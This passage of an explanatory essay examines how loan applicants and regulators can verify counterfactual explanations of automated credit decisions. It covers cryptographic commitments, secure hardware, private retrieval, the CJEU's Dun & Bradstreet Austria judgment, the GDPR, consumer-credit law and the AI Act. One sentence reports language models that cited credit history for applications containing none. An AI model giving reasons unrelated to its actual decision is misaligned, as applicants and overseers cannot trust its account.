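The model may also be less secret than the term "zero-knowledge" suggests. Most systems for neural networks hide the weights but disclose the architecture, although Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) have begun work on hiding both. The proof adds nothing to what the letter reveals, but a single counterfactual in the letter can be enough to copy the loan model. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (Guo, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) suggests slightly altering counterfactuals so that a provider can later recognise a model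 trained on them. This helps to detect copying but doesn't prevent it.

### Secure hardware and confidential inspection

Secure hardware can provide much of the same assurance with far less computation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement about what it ran. The lender could load the committed model into one, submit (30, 2, 6) and (60, 2, 6), and send the applicant the signed results. The lender could also run an exact solver there, which would support the minimality claim without relying on CROWN's loose bounds.

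The applicant would then have to trust the chip. Wang points out that this hardware is proprietary, has limited memory and is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, signed statements are available for Nvidia's H100 chip, but the vendor's security guarantee excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious if the lender keeps the machine in its own building, because the lender is the party with a reason to tamper with it. Renting the hardware from an independent cloud company would reduce the risk.

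A regulator could instead inspect the model confidentially. Inspectors can ask about things that no proof covers, such as where the data came from, why the lender chose its distance measure and whether staff override the model. But the public has to trust the inspectors, and they might inspect a different model from the one that made the decisions.

A commitment solves much of that last problem with almost no extra work. If the lender published one in January, an inspector or a court with the power to demand the model can check whether the file it receives matches the commitment. The inspector can then rerun the March decisions and check the letters with an exact solver, without any zero-knowledge proofs. For most lenders this is probably the best place to start. Proofs are more useful to applicants who don't trust the inspector or whose cases no inspector will review.

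### Hiding the applicant from the lender

An applicant may also want to keep her data secret. Before she applies for a loan, she might want to know what would get her approved, without telling the lender that her income is low. In *Private Counterfactual Retrieval*, Nomeir, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) show how she could find the most similar accepted applicant without revealing her own data.

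Two servers hold copies of the same list of accepted applicants. Suppose the only feature is income, a new applicant earns 30, and someone on the list earns 60. The new applicant picks a random number, say 5, and sends 30 + 5 = 35 to one server and 30 + 2 × 5 = 40 to the other. The servers return the squared distances from these numbers to 60, which are 625 and 400. She subtracts 5² from the first and 10² from the second, leaving 600 and 300. She then calculates 2 × 600 − 300 = 900, which is the squared distance between 30 and 60.

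She uses the same two queries to repeat the calculation for everyone on the list, and privately retrieves the closest case. In the real scheme, the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so each query looks completely random to the server that receives it. The servers also add shared noise that cancels when she combines their answers.

The privacy guarantee fails if the servers share what they received, because they can then recover the applicant's number by computing 2 × 35 − 40 = 30. At least one server should therefore be outside the lender's control. The applicant also learns something about the other people on the list, including how far each of them is from her. Nomeir and colleagues reduce this leak by revealing only differences between distances or by adding small errors to the distances, but they can't eliminate it.

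Like NICE, the scheme draws on past cases, so the person it finds may be much farther away than the nearest input the model would approve. The scheme also doesn't prove that the people on the list are real or that the current model would accept them.

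## What the law lets people demand and verify

Few lenders will volunteer proofs or open their models to inspectors, so what an applicant can check depends largely on what the law lets her demand. In the EU, her main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case on this right, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, arose from a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided it in February 2025.

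### A good score and a refusal

A phone company refused CK, an Austrian customer, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires.

The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that it hadn't told her enough. The agency still disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

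The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received contradicted the reason for the refusal. The information showed very good credit standing, but she had been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. In the terms used for the loan letter, the identity claim seems to have failed, because the calculation the agency described to her wasn't the one that led to the refusal.

The court appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to disclose at least:

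- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, which would require the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought that without such disclosures the right would be meaningless, since any company could supply false information.

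If a list like this gave other applicants' data along with their scores, our loan applicant could put the data through the lender's stated formula and see whether the results matched. But four entries would generally be enough to work out the loan model's three weights and its constant, even if the lender had disclosed no formula. Each entry would also reveal someone else's income and debts. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles people to verify an explanation, and what to do about trade secrets and other people's data.

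The right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision. It rejected the argument that an agency only calculates scores while its customers make the decisions. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the calculation counts if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. People can therefore ask the agency for an explanation as well as the lender, which may not have the agency's model.

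### A right to the truth, but not to a test

In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the automated decision-making mechanism and its result. The agency has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so explaining a different calculation would breach this duty. The agency also can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is complex.

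The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so the CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. This suits a reader who wants to understand the decision, but she would need the formula to check it. The judgment doesn't stop a lender from sending the formula as well, but it doesn't generally entitle the reader to it.

The CJEU then came close to endorsing counterfactuals. It said the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. But courts may accept such an explanation without being required to, and the judgment doesn't specify which variation to report or require the smallest one that would have changed the result. A lender might therefore comply by saying that €30,000 more income or five more years in the job would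 have led to approval, or perhaps even that €10,000 more income would still have led to a refusal.

The Vienna court had asked directly whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to tell whether it is accurate. The CJEU merged this with a broader question about how full an explanation must be, and its answer doesn't mention checking the explanation. It discusses accuracy mainly for the personal data, which people can already see and verify under another part of Article 15. That right would help the applicant if a credit bureau had reported her debt wrongly.

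CK did benefit from the contradiction in her case. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, and that her right also covered any explanation of why the two results differed. But the mistake was unusually obvious. Someone given a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal would have no contradiction to cite.

The judgment also limits selective explanations in principle, because people must be able to understand which of their personal data the decision used. Bob, the fictional lender who hid the effect of gender, would have had to tell Alice that his model used her gender, even if the counterfactual he sent her changed only income and years worked. She would still have had to trust that he had disclosed all the data it used.

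### What goes to the authority instead

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

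Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR also lets authorities obtain from a company all the personal data and information they need for their tasks. An authority checking a lender's letter could presumably use this power to get the model, the decision logs and the code that generated the explanation. The table shows how this applies to the four claims in the letter.

| Claim | What the applicant can demand | What an authority or court could do |
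|---|---|---|
| Validity | A true explanation, but no chance to submit test inputs | Run the changed input through the model |
| Minimality | Nothing specific | Run an exact solver, if the model allows it and the lender has stated a distance measure |
| Selection | To know which of her data the decision used, but not how the lender chose the counterfactual | Rerun the lender's procedure, without being able to exclude undisclosed runs |
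| Identity | An explanation of any contradiction she notices | Compare the model with logged decisions and with letters that applicants kept |

The right-hand column describes what an authority could do but is not required to do. The Vienna court had suggested that an authority might receive the secret material and independently check whether the company's information was accurate. The CJEU accepted that an authority could receive the material, but described its task as balancing interests to decide how much the person may see. An authority could therefore read a formula, agree that it is a trade secret and send the applicant a summary without running the March model.

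The power to obtain information is also of little use if the information no longer exists. A lender that overwrote its March model in June can't hand it over in September. This is another reason for lenders to archive their models and publish commitments to them, but the judgment doesn't require either.

### A loan refused in December 2026

The EU has a more specific rule for consumer loans. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives people a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that this right is easier to invoke than the GDPR's. It applies whenever the assessment involved automated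 processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the score.

The directive doesn't specify what the explanation should contain. Górski expects courts to look to the GDPR, which uses similar language, but national courts have often read the GDPR narrowly. German and Austrian courts have refused people the information they would need to recalculate their own scores, and an Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weight a system gave each factor. Overall weights can mislead, because a model might give income half the weight in general while credit history decided a particular case. The CJEU later emphasized how a company reached a "specific result", which makes an explanation that contains only such weights harder to defend.

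The EU's AI Act adds a third right. Under Article 86, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 86 should matter more for decisions such as hiring, where a person often makes the final choice and the GDPR right may not apply.

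The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it didn't amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the act's remaining provisions began to apply, so Article 86 appears to be in force already.

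Companies nevertheless have two arguments for ignoring Article 86. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly later. A hiring system that a private company installs before December 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gained time.

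The omnibus also lets equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights go through the market surveillance authorities to obtain documentation produced under the act. This could help them investigate discrimination, although companies don't yet have to produce most of the documentation for high-risk systems.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to reduce companies' compliance costs, partly by amending the GDPR (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's original draft would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try this against applicants who pool their letters, although contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR. The changes were still proposals in September 2026, when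 campaigners warned that they put AI companies' interests above citizens' rights (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026).

Under US law, a lender that refuses credit generally has to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can therefore list "length of employment" and not say that five more years would have been enough. Without that counterfactual, she has no changed input to test. If the lender relied on a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it, which at least lets her check some of the inputs.

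### Explanations that don't justify the decision

Some critics think these laws ask for the wrong thing. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but people learn nothing they can use. In studies Górski cites, lawyers struggled to understand tools that highlight the most influential parts of a text. Those studies are weaker evidence against counterfactuals, which people can read as ordinary sentences.

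Górski's alternative is a justification. People expect judges to give reasons based on facts and law, not a record of their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert can't just report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score. To justify refusing our applicant, the bank would set out the facts about her, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument from them to the decision.

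A justification would give her something to argue with, but a lender can write a respectable one afterward for almost any refusal, even if the model based its decision on something else. The language models that cited credit history for mortgage applications containing none show that a plausible reason may have little to do with the decision. A counterfactual makes at least one testable claim about the model, so replacing it with a justification would make the lender's account harder to check, while requiring both would avoid this problem.

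In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) accept that an explanation can reveal errors but ask whether it gives anyone grounds to overturn a decision. They distinguish recourse, where a person accepts the decision and tries to change her circumstances, from contestation, where she argues that the decision was wrong.

They judge the decision by the lender's own standards. Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. A refusal is then wrong if

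p(x) > τ, but p̂(x̃) ≤ τ

Here p(x) is the true chance of repayment for someone with her real details x, p̂ is the lender's model, and x̃ is the data the lender has on file. Either a bad model or bad data could cause the error. She would have an even stronger case if she could show that she would have repaid, whatever the chance for people like her.

A counterfactual usually can't establish either. Suppose a letter tells someone that €100 more income would have been enough. She might reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals, even combined with good intuitions, show only that there is an error somewhere near the person. They identify three kinds of evidence that should change the lender's mind:

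- Equally good models disagree about her, as the loan model and its equally accurate rival would if she had five more years in her job.
- The lender has wrong information. Someone with an income of €60,000, 2 years in her job and €6,000 of debt qualifies, but not if her file lists the debt as €16,000.
- The lender overlooked something decisive, such as proof that she has already repaid a similar loan.

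They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence. The rights to see and correct personal data clearly help when the lender's information is wrong, and the right to express a point of view gives an applicant a chance to present what the lender overlooked. Evidence from rival models seems much harder to get, because the lender would have to train them or give someone else the data to do so.

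Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals partly as a way to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that Wachter and colleagues never showed when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. But refusing a loan can be unlawful even if the lender's prediction about repayment is accurate, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the lender's own standards. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she had been 50 or younger. She could use this as evidence of age discrimination without proving that she would have repaid.

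Article 22(4) of the GDPR itself prohibits basing solely automated decisions on racial or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race, like one that changes only her age, would therefore be very useful to her in a dispute. But a lender that found one could, like Bob, send her a different explanation, and the CJEU's judgment doesn't clearly entitle her to see the counterfactuals it didn't send.
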